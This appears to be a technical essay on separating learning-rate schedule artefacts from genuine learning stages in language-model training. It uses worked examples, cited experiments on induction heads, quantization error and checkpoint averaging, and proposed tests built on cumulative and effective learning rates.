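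We can add a river to the earlier example by introducing a second parameter, y, and subtracting 0.01y from the loss, so that the valley slopes gently downhill as y grows. In 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the river part of the loss falls by 0.01. If the rate then drops to 0.01, the total loss falls by about 0.024 in the next 250 steps, and only 0.00025 of that comes from the river. The loss falls fastest right after the rate drops, even though the network is then moving along the river at a tenth of its earlier speed.

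To look for such a valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate. They measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite hillsides. They also started a second run from the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens and decayed its learning rate over 5 billion tokens. Along the line from the start to the end of that run, the loss fell smoothly, as it would on the way down one hillside.

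Less noise doesn't improve all predictions equally. Wen and colleagues argue that the steep directions mostly belong to tokens that are hard to predict, and they illustrate this with an invented language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. In a simple model of this language, the curvature belonging to a city is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the names. It is 0 if everyone in the city has the same name and 0.5 if two names are equally common. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, the advantage of a decaying rate over a constant one was larger for cities with more varied names (a rank correlation of 0.388). For cities where the name was nearly certain, the decaying rate gave a slightly higher loss.

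Less noise in the steep directions could also affect the separate measures of behaviour used to check a boundary. For example, a model could suddenly get better at predicting one kind of word and not another because the noise fell, even though it looks as if the model has acquired a new ability.

### When the data changes at the same time

Model developers often change the training data when they start lowering the learning rate. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 13 European languages for 715,000 steps. Over the last 10 per cent of training, they lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and raised the share of high-quality text, such as books, news and encyclopedias, to 30 per cent. The loss dropped sharply, which they attribute to the data.

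They compared several data mixtures, but only in runs with a decaying learning rate. The table shows where the test losses from those runs fit in a complete comparison.

| Learning rate | 10% high-quality text | 30% high-quality text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | not reported | not reported |
| Decaying | 2.30 | 2.16 |

The extra high-quality text therefore lowered the test loss by 0.14 when the learning rate was decaying. The results don't show how much the decay contributed. If the model had trained for the same number of steps at a constant rate with 10 per cent high-quality text, the decay would account for a drop of 0.10 if the loss had reached 2.40, but almost nothing if it had reached 2.31.

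An earlier part of the run gives some support to Aksenova and colleagues. After 46,000 steps, they cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.0005, which should remove about 80 per cent of the noise floor. The final decay could remove only the remaining 20 per cent, so it should lower the loss about a quarter as much as the earlier cut did. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the gradient noise stayed the same. Another passage in the paper gives the learning rate for the constant phase as 0.00005, which doesn't fit the rest of the paper's description.

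To fill in the table, researchers would start all four runs from the same checkpoint, just before the decay. They should evaluate every run on the same fixed set of text, because if the new training text is easier to predict, the training loss drops at the first step, before any parameter has moved. A linear decay starts from the full learning rate, so its effect on the loss builds up gradually. The original run counts as one of the four, so the comparison would add at most three runs, each a tenth as long as the full training run.

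All four runs are necessary because the effects may not be additive. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that varied both schedules. In one set, a 630-million-parameter model first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate decayed throughout this second period, introducing the mathematical text earlier, mixed with web text, gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end gave a lower loss. The effect of a data change under one learning-rate schedule can therefore differ from its effect under another.

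The same experiments also suggest a way to separate the two causes without extra runs. In all 19 comparisons of when to start the decay, the final loss was lowest when the decay started well after the mathematical text was introduced and took up only the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining steps. Developers who follow this advice will change the data and the learning rate at different steps, so a detector could find two boundaries instead of one.

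Some runs change even more at once. As the learning rate began to fall, the *MoganBert-TR* (2026) run, which trained a Turkish language model, lengthened the context from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, hid fewer words from the model and switched to better text. About halfway through the decay, the run split into two branches that differed only in context length. Comparing the branches can isolate the effect of the longer context over the second half of the decay, but it can't separate the effects of the other changes from one another.

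### Real changes during decay

If the loss improves by the same amount no matter when the learning rate decays, that is one sign that decay mostly exposes earlier progress. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that decay improved the loss by about 2.45 per cent, with little variation, in models that generate text by gradually filling in or correcting a whole passage. Decay did not change which learning rate or batch size worked best. These results are consistent with decay lowering a noise floor, but a real change of constant size would look the same.

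Changes in circuits are harder to explain by noise alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model. Two came from the ends of separate final phases in which the learning rate decayed. On a multiple-choice task about colours, accuracy jumped from 38 to 98 per cent in the final phase. Circuit reuse, which measures how consistently the same components matter across examples of a task, rose to 30–33 per cent after staying between 0 and 15 per cent for most of training. On a task where the model must identify who receives an object, circuit reuse fell from 19–26 per cent to 7 per cent.

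These are probably real changes in how the model solves the tasks, but the learning rate may not have caused them. Each final phase also used about 51 billion tokens of specially selected text, which the paper suggests is the likely reason for the jumps in accuracy.

A cleaner experiment concerns quantization, the rounding of a trained network's parameters to save memory. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured how much quantization raised the loss at successive checkpoints of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. This quantization error rose early in training, stayed almost flat for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate decayed.

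They then trained their own 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, adding branches in which the learning-rate decay started at 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion tokens. The error rose sharply in every branch and ended at a similar level, although some branches had seen many times more data than others. So the sharp rise follows the decay and depends little on the amount of training data.

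A falling noise floor can't explain this rise. In a valley with fixed curvature h, rounding errors with mean square δ² that are unrelated to the parameter's position add hδ²/2 to the average loss, wherever the parameter is. So either the curvature or the size of the rounding errors must have changed.

Other measurements point to curvature. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of saved checkpoints and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus, this estimate of sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during decay. This is consistent with the learning rate having limited the curvature, because training can remain stable in sharper regions when the rate is lower.

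The difference also affects later training. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints on conversational data and tested them on six general tasks. Checkpoints from the decay phase lost more of their original ability, and fine-tuning changed their internal representations more. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly claim the decay caused the sharpening, because they studied models that other groups had trained. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran branches that provide the missing control for the closely related quantization error.

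Decay therefore appears to move the parameters to a sharper region, which is a real change. It is less clear whether the learned solution changes, because a network can compute the same function at parameter values with very different sharpness, as in the example of two weights whose product is 1.

Decay can also distort an LLC curve. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss of the sampled settings and multiplies the difference by nβ. If the sampler explores the whole width of the valley, that average doesn't depend on how far up the hillside the checkpoint was. So if decay moves the checkpoint down the hillside and changes nothing else, the LLC estimate rises by nβ times the drop in loss. Hoogland and colleagues used a multiplier of about 22 for their language model, so a drop of 0.07 would raise the estimate by about 1.5, nearly as much as it fell in stage LM3.

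That language model had a constant learning rate, but the regression model's was falling during LR5, so the slight rise in its LLC during that stage could be an artefact of this kind. Pulling the sampled settings more strongly towards the checkpoint would reduce the effect, because they would then stay on the hillside with it.

### Measuring each checkpoint with less noise

To reduce these artefacts, researchers can give each checkpoint a short learning-rate decay before measuring it. They save checkpoints from a run with a constant rate, start a branch from each one, lower the rate to near zero, and measure the network at the end of the branch. All the measurements then come from networks with about the same low level of noise.

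Wen and colleagues found that the final loss hardly depends on the length of the decay, as long as it takes up 8 to 12 per cent of training. The extra compute depends on which checkpoints researchers branch from to run the decays. If each decay is a tenth as long as the training before it, branching from 20 evenly spaced checkpoints adds about 105 per cent to the compute for the run. Branching from 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, nearly as many as Pythia has, would take about seven times as much compute as the run itself. Checkpoints at successive powers of two add only about 20 per cent, because most of the branches are short. The eight decay runs in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) were about 20 per cent as long as the training before them, and decays of that length would double all these figures.

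Branches also introduce errors. The network keeps learning during the decay, so a branch from step 10,000 with 1,000 steps of linear decay gets roughly as far as the main run does by step 10,500. Boundaries can therefore appear up to about 5 per cent too early. When Wen and colleagues started a decay just after a loss spike, the final validation loss was 0.02 higher, and a detector might wrongly flag that increase as a turn in the curve.

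Averaging the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints takes much less compute, because it needs no extra training. *MaP* (2025) treats each checkpoint as an ideal parameter setting plus random noise. If the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, averaging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. In the one-parameter example, averaging ten checkpoints lowers the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.0026, about as much as a tenfold cut in the learning rate. *WSM* (2025) extends this connection between averaging and decay by converting different shapes of learning-rate decay into different weights for the average.

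The independence assumption holds for steep directions but not for flat ones. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, almost none of a parameter's initial displacement remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, about 90 per cent remains after 1,000 steps, so averaging checkpoints 1,000 steps apart removes little of the noise.

Averaging checkpoints can match the effect of a real learning-rate decay quite closely. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) split a training run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, one with a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints at first scored higher on benchmarks than the branch with the decay, and later scored about the same. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used averages to track the model's progress without separate decay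 runs. Averaging raised the model's benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant and by less once the rate was decaying, as we would expect if averaging and decay remove the same noise.

Averaging checkpoints works badly when the network is changing quickly, which is when stage boundaries matter most. In the ByteDance team's experiments, after 204 billion tokens of training, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than the latest checkpoint alone. The team usually averaged ten checkpoints. For Pythia, ten checkpoints 1,000 steps apart span 9,000 steps, which is longer than the period in which induction heads and several other circuits form. An average across that period would mix networks with and without the circuits.

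Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a poor network even when both compute the same function. In the two-weight example, averaging (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) gives (5.5, 0.55), whose product is about 3 instead of 1.

Decaying every checkpoint can hide real changes in a different way. In the branches that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained, the quantization error ended at about the same level wherever the decay started. A curve through the ends of the branches would be nearly flat and wouldn't show the sharp rise during decay, although that rise is a real effect of the schedule. If a boundary remains after every checkpoint is decayed, the original run's learning-rate decay can't have caused it, but a boundary that disappears could have been either a schedule artefact or a change that the schedule triggered.

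## Tests that separate the schedule from learning

Giving every checkpoint its own learning-rate decay removes some effects of the schedule from the measurements, but it can't show where a boundary would have fallen under another schedule. To find that out, researchers have to retrain the network with a different schedule. The result is easier to interpret if they first predict where the boundary would fall if the schedule affected only the speed of learning.

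### How far a warmup should move a boundary

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise. The parameters w change at the rate

dw/dt = −η(t) · ∇L(w),

where t is training time, η(t) is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Let τ be the cumulative learning rate. It grows at the rate dτ/dt = η(t), and dividing the first equation by the second gives

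dw/dτ = −∇L(w).

The learning rate no longer appears in the equation, so two runs that start from the same parameters will have the same parameters at every value of τ. The schedule determines only how many steps a run takes to reach a given τ.

Suppose that at a constant rate η, a boundary falls at step t₀, where τ = ηt₀. With a linear warmup lasting W steps, τ is only ηt²/(2W) at step t. When the warmup ends, τ is ηW/2, half of what the constant rate would have given, and from then on it grows by η per step. Setting the two values of τ equal gives the boundary's new position:

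- t₀ + W/2, if t₀ is at least W/2;
- √(2Wt₀), if t₀ is smaller.

A warmup of 1,430 steps, like Pythia's, would move a boundary at step 5,000 to step 5,715 and one at step 100 to about step 535. The delay is never more than half the warmup length, but it changes the spacing of early boundaries. Boundaries at steps 50 and 500 would move to about steps 378 and 1,196, so the ratio between them would fall from 10 to about 3.

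Learning-rate decay can prevent a boundary from appearing. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 2,000 steps of a run, those steps add as much to τ as 1,000 steps at the full rate. The run therefore ends before reaching a boundary that would have appeared 1,200 steps after the decay began if the rate had stayed constant.

The slope per step is η times the slope per unit of τ, so peaks and troughs stay at the same τ as long as the learning rate η is above zero. The steepest point can move, because a rising learning rate makes the later part of a climb look steeper when plotted against steps. A detector based on the steepest slope should therefore use a curve plotted against τ.

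### What breaks the rule

The simplest problem is that large steps can produce a different result from small ones with the same cumulative learning rate. With a loss of w²/2, 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 shrink w to about 0.003 per cent of its starting value. Five steps at a rate of 2 give the same cumulative learning rate of 10, but each step flips the sign of w and leaves its size unchanged. The rule fails when the learning rate gets close to the stability limit, which is most likely early in training.

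Accumulated gradient noise also depends on the step size. At learning rate η, reaching a cumulative learning rate of τ takes τ/η steps, and each adds noise with variance η²σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient and B is the batch size. The total variance is τησ²/B, so halving the learning rate halves the variance accumulated by the same τ.

In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out what this does to the loss in kernel regression, which is simple enough to analyse. When they measured time by τ, the schedule affected only the noise, whose strength is proportional to η/B, and not the average direction of movement. Apart from a constant, the loss is then approximately the sum of two parts. The first shows how much the model has learned and depends only on τ. The second adds up the noise from every earlier step, with older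 noise counting for less. If the schedule changes, a turn in the first part should stay at the same τ, while a turn in the second can move with the schedule, as the drop to a lower noise floor does.

Li and colleagues also used this form to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. But kernel regression has a bowl-shaped loss, where noise can't send training towards a different solution. *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (2022) applies the same change of clock to more complicated landscapes, where the noise level, or effective temperature, still varies during training. In such a landscape, a schedule could change which solution the network reaches and when.

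Adam needs a different measure of training time when the batch size changes. It rescales gradients by their recent size, so it behaves somewhat like SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the full learning rate. Suppose the true slope is 0.01 and the noise from one example has a standard deviation of 1. With a batch of one, the sign is right 50.4 per cent of the time, and average progress per step is 0.8 per cent of the learning rate. With a batch of 100, the sign is right 54 per cent of the time, and average progress is 8 per cent, ten times as much.

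In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the general result for kernel regression. For SignSGD, the clock is the cumulative learning rate times √B, where B is the batch size. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the clock doesn't depend on B. Their language-model experiments suggest that the √B clock also describes other sign-based optimizers better. The gain from larger batches eventually levels off, because the gradient's sign is already almost always right.

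In the usual form of weight decay, the learning rate scales both the gradient step and the shrinking of the weights, so the change of clock still works if the decay strength stays fixed. The change of clock fails if the strength changes during training or differs between the runs being compared. Weight decay also keeps the weights smaller, and in many networks a step of a given size has more effect on smaller weights.

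### Moving the schedule on purpose

Any of several measures of training progress could determine when a boundary appears. The table shows a run with a constant learning rate and a boundary at step 4,000. Each column gives the step where the boundary should appear after a change to the run, if that column's measure determines the timing.

| Change to the run | Steps | Tokens | Cumulative learning rate | √B × cumulative learning rate |
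|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 2,000-step warmup | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Halve the learning rate | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Double the batch size | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,828 |

No single change separates all four clocks. After the change in batch size, the step count and the cumulative learning rate still predict the same timing, so researchers need at least two new runs. The predicted shifts also have to be larger than the checkpoint spacing and the usual differences between seeds. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, researchers could not reliably detect the 715-step delay from Pythia's warmup.

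The next step is to move a schedule event, such as the end of warmup, the start of decay or a jump in batch size, and check whether the boundary moves with it.

| Result | Supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary moves with the event | Schedule artefact or schedule-triggered change | The event only speeds up or slows down a change that was about to happen |
| The boundary stays at the same reading of some clock | Schedule-shifted change, or one that ignores the schedule | The detector is dividing up a smooth drift |
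| The boundary vanishes | Schedule artefact or schedule-triggered change | Training ended too early, or the detector missed it |

If a stage boundary moves with the scheduled event, it is clearly connected to the schedule, but its position doesn't show whether the network learned anything. A lower noise floor can explain the drops in loss that You et al. saw after cutting the learning rate, but not the rise in quantization error that Catalan-Tatjer et al. saw during decay. To distinguish an artefact from a change in the network triggered by the schedule, researchers have to compare what the networks compute after reducing the noise equally in each.

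A boundary that stays at the same point on a clock, such as cumulative learning rate, has passed a harder test, because the schedule event no longer explains it. But the detector could still have produced the boundary, since a hidden Markov model that divides steady growth into five states could also put its boundaries at the same cumulative learning rates every time.

If the boundary stays at the same token count, the training text at that point could also be the cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this for induction heads, which emerged between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Replacing the most influential samples in that window with influential samples from either earlier or later in training worked better than replacing them with random samples. The heads also kept developing with 95 per cent of the samples in the window masked. Their formation seems to depend more on accumulated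 training than on a few special texts.

### A warmup experiment with a diffusion language model

In *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026) moved a warmup and measured three transitions. They trained a 170-million-parameter masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in hidden tokens, and tested it on gaps such as "the ___ of". In text held out from training, this gap might contain "end", "rest" or "state".

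The support measure is how often the model prefers tokens that occur in a gap to similarly common tokens that don't. The two frequency measures are how often it gives the most common filler the highest score and how often it puts pairs of fillers in the right order. Each transition was dated to the first checkpoint that reached 90 per cent of the largest gain.

The original runs used three seeds. For the comparison, Müller and colleagues trained a single seed with an added 384-step warmup. The table converts their token counts to steps of 409,600 tokens. All three transitions originally came after step 192, which is half the length of the warmup, so the ideal rule predicts a 192-step delay for each.

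| Transition | Original runs | Predicted with warmup | Observed with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 284 | 476 | 456 |
| Most common filler | 572 | 764 | 468 |
| Order of pairs | 604 | 796 | 624 |

The support transition moved by 172 steps, close to the prediction. The transition for the order of pairs moved by only 20 steps, and the one for the most common filler came 104 steps earlier than the original average. The three transitions kept their order, but the gap between the first two shrank from 288 steps to 12, so another seed could easily reverse them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on the schedule.

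The dating rule, which marks when a score reaches 90 per cent of its final gain, may explain part of the mismatch. Suppose a score climbs in a straight line until training ends at step 864. The rule dates the change to step 778. If a warmup delays the climb by 192 steps, the final gain is smaller and the score reaches 90 per cent of it at step 797, so the rule shows a delay of only 19 steps. A score that rises quickly and then creeps upward could even seem to change earlier with the warmup than without it. Plotting the whole curves against the cumulative learning rate would test the clock better than comparing these dates.

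### Induction heads that need a warmup

Qu and Liu found in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule* (January 2026) that a warmup can also decide whether a change happens within a given amount of training. They trained a two-layer transformer on web text at fixed learning rates of 0.00006, 0.0006 and 0.006 for 50,000, 5,000 and 500 steps respectively, so that each run had the same cumulative learning rate of 3. None of the runs developed induction heads.

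Qu and Liu then added a 100-step warmup. Induction heads formed when the learning rate levelled off at 0.0006, but not at the higher or lower rate. At 0.006 the heads were still missing after 5,000 steps, ten times as long as in the matched run. Of the warmup lengths tested at 0.0006, 100 steps produced the heads fastest. Adding a cosine decay made little difference.

A difference in cumulative learning rate can't easily explain this. Over 5,000 steps, a 100-step warmup lowers the total by 1 per cent, and the ideal rule predicts a delay of 50 steps. Instead, only the run with the warmup formed induction heads. Full-sized steps at the start may push the network into a region where these heads are harder to learn, but Qu and Liu didn't test this.

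Within the length of these runs, the change behaves as if the schedule triggered it. But a warmup isn't always necessary. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, induction heads formed at a constant learning rate of 0.001, in a stage that began at a cumulative learning rate of 8.5. The models and batch sizes differ, but Qu and Liu's fixed-rate runs may have stopped too early to show the change. Their experiment is also small, and they mention no repeats with other seeds.

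It would still be misleading to call the formation of induction heads intrinsic to the model and data without naming the range of learning-rate schedules. A researcher who had tried only Qu and Liu's fixed rates would have concluded that this model doesn't form induction heads, even though a clear stage appears with the successful warmup.

### Predicting when induction heads emerge

Batch size and context length have a more regular effect. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, 29 of which they had trained themselves on a billion tokens each. The other six were Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens, induction heads emerge after

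updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Model size made no significant difference. To check the result, Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the average onset, calculated on a log scale, with the formula's value. The last column gives the observed onset in updates at the full learning rate, assuming their cosine decay ends at a learning rate of zero.

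| Batch size | Context length | Formula | Observed onset | Warmup length | Onset in full-rate updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 9,770 | 15,400 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,610 | 6,730 | 2,440 | 5,510 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,210 | 610 | 2,900 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 2,870 | 305 | 2,700 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 76 | 920 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 19 | 700 |

The standard deviation across seeds was about 2 to 16 per cent. The formula has larger errors, up to 37 per cent in this table, but it gets the broad pattern right over a 25-fold range.

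Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation overstates how well the formula predicts. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so the prediction and the observation share a factor that varies about 4,000-fold. When they predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance, which is still a strong result for a formula with only two inputs.

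The warmup always lasted 1 per cent of the updates, so it took many more updates in the runs with short contexts and small batches. Converting to full-rate updates lowers the exponent from 0.56 to 0.50 between context lengths of 64 and 2,048, but barely changes it between batch sizes of 16 and 512, from 0.40 to 0.41. The warmup therefore accounts for a small part of the apparent effect of context length and almost none of the effect of batch size.

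These exponents also help to choose between the clocks. The exponent for batch size would be 0 if induction heads emerged after a fixed number of steps, 1 if they emerged after a fixed number of tokens, and 0.5 under the √B clock. The fit to all 35 models gives 0.37, and the fits to the six configurations with three seeds average 0.47, so the √B clock comes closest. But Aoyama and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0005 in all their own runs, and the formula doesn't include the learning rate, so it can't show how the onset would move if that rate changed.

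They also changed the data while keeping the batch size and context length fixed. Longer texts contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which an induction head can exploit, so context length might matter only because it increases repetition. To separate the two, they selected 64-token passages so that between 30 and 100 per cent of them contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score climb faster after the onset (rank correlation 0.93), but had no significant effect on the onset itself (−0.64, p = 0.12). Only seven settings formed induction heads, so the test could have missed a moderate effect on the onset.

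At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed. In a separate set of 60 models, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When this happened only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed. If a boundary disappears when the data lacks the relevant pattern, the schedule is very unlikely to have caused it.

Batch size mostly shifts the onset, but it may also change the solution. Models trained with larger batches ended up with weaker induction heads. As the batch size rose, the onset kept coming earlier, but the final loss first fell and then rose. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models with an earlier onset eventually reach the same solution.

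### Why Pythia's induction heads have several dates

For Pythia, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. That point is well inside the warmup, when the learning rate is 27 per cent of its peak. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, report a later point, around step 1,000, for seven Pythia models.

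Sources can disagree even about the same experiment. Aoyama and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives 2.5 to 5 billion. At Pythia's batch size, the first window would start at about step 480 and the second at about step 1,190.

The choice of measure explains little of the difference. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to three other measures of induction, and the resulting onsets for Pythia fall between about 320 and 450 updates.

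The rule for dating the onset matters much more. Suppose a prefix-matching score stays at 0.02 through the early checkpoints, then reaches 0.3 at step 1,000 and 0.8 at step 2,000. A straight line through the last two points, extended backward, reaches 0.02 at step 440, or at about step 680 if the step axis is logarithmic. With a threshold of 0.5, the onset is at step 1,400 if the researcher interpolates, or at step 2,000 if the researcher takes the first checkpoint above the threshold.

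Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show whether a stage comes from the schedule or from learning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) so trained a new 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The new model saw its training data in a different order from the original.

Warmup could account for much of the date of an early onset. Under the ideal rule, an onset at step 1,000 corresponds to only 350 steps at the full learning rate, and an onset at step 390 to 53. Warmup has less effect on later onsets, however. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads, which help a model work out a task from a few examples, appear at around step 16,000. Without the warmup, they would appear only 715 steps earlier, a difference of 4 per cent.

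The runs in the table above allow a rough estimate of when induction heads should emerge in Pythia. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, they emerged after about 700 full-rate updates. Pythia uses four times as many tokens per update, so if progress per update grows with the square root of that number, the heads should emerge after about 350 full-rate updates. Because of its warmup, Pythia reaches the equivalent of 350 full-rate updates at almost exactly step 1,000. The agreement may be luck, because the estimate ignores differences between the models and their peak learning rates. A Pythia run without warmup would test the estimate directly.

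### Effective learning rate as a common clock

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, found a quantity that predicts the loss better than the learning rate alone. The effective learning rate of a weight matrix is its learning rate divided by its norm,

effective rate = η / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It measures how large the updates are relative to the weights.

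Liu and colleagues trained language models with learning rates that rose steadily, fell steadily, oscillated, or followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule. At every step, they rescaled the weights so that all the runs had the same effective learning rate. The loss curves nearly coincided. The average gap was below 0.005 in all 26 comparisons, with a median of 0.0025. In their main test model, changing only the initial parameters produced a gap of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced a gap of 0.016. The matched runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so their small gaps reflect only the differences in learning rate and norm.

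A turn in the learning rate therefore doesn't have to produce a turn in the loss if the norm changes with it. The reverse problem is more relevant to existing studies, because an effective rate can halve when a norm doubles, even if the learning rate is constant. In a run without weight decay, the norms grew steadily, so the effective rate fell faster than the learning rate did. Researchers who rely on a constant learning rate to exclude the schedule should also check the norms in saved checkpoints.

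Weight decay affected the loss mainly through this ratio. Removing weight decay changed the loss curve substantially, but when Liu and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate to restore the original effective rate, the average gap between the curves shrank to 0.0048.

These runs had the same effective rate at every step, so they don't show that runs with different effective schedules reach the same loss at the same cumulative effective rate. For such runs, Liu and colleagues used the formula of Li and colleagues, with the effective rate in place of the learning rate. The formula still needs a separate term for noise. They fitted it to four runs and predicted the loss of two others that used Hyperball to hold the norms fixed. The typical error was 0.021, compared with 0.251 for the same formula with the ordinary learning rate.

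The match also depends on the architecture. In one model, removing query and key normalization from the attention heads raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Also fixing the adjustable scales in the remaining normalization layers raised it to 0.018, about as large as the gap between seeds. Rapid oscillations in the learning rate and norm weakened the match too.

The cumulative effective rate is therefore a better common clock than the step count for the part of the loss that reflects learning, provided researchers account for noise separately. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss and note that two runs with matching loss curves can still have different parameters and internal representations. Before using this clock to compare boundaries in the LLC or in a prefix-matching score, researchers would need to check that the curves for those measures also coincide across runs.
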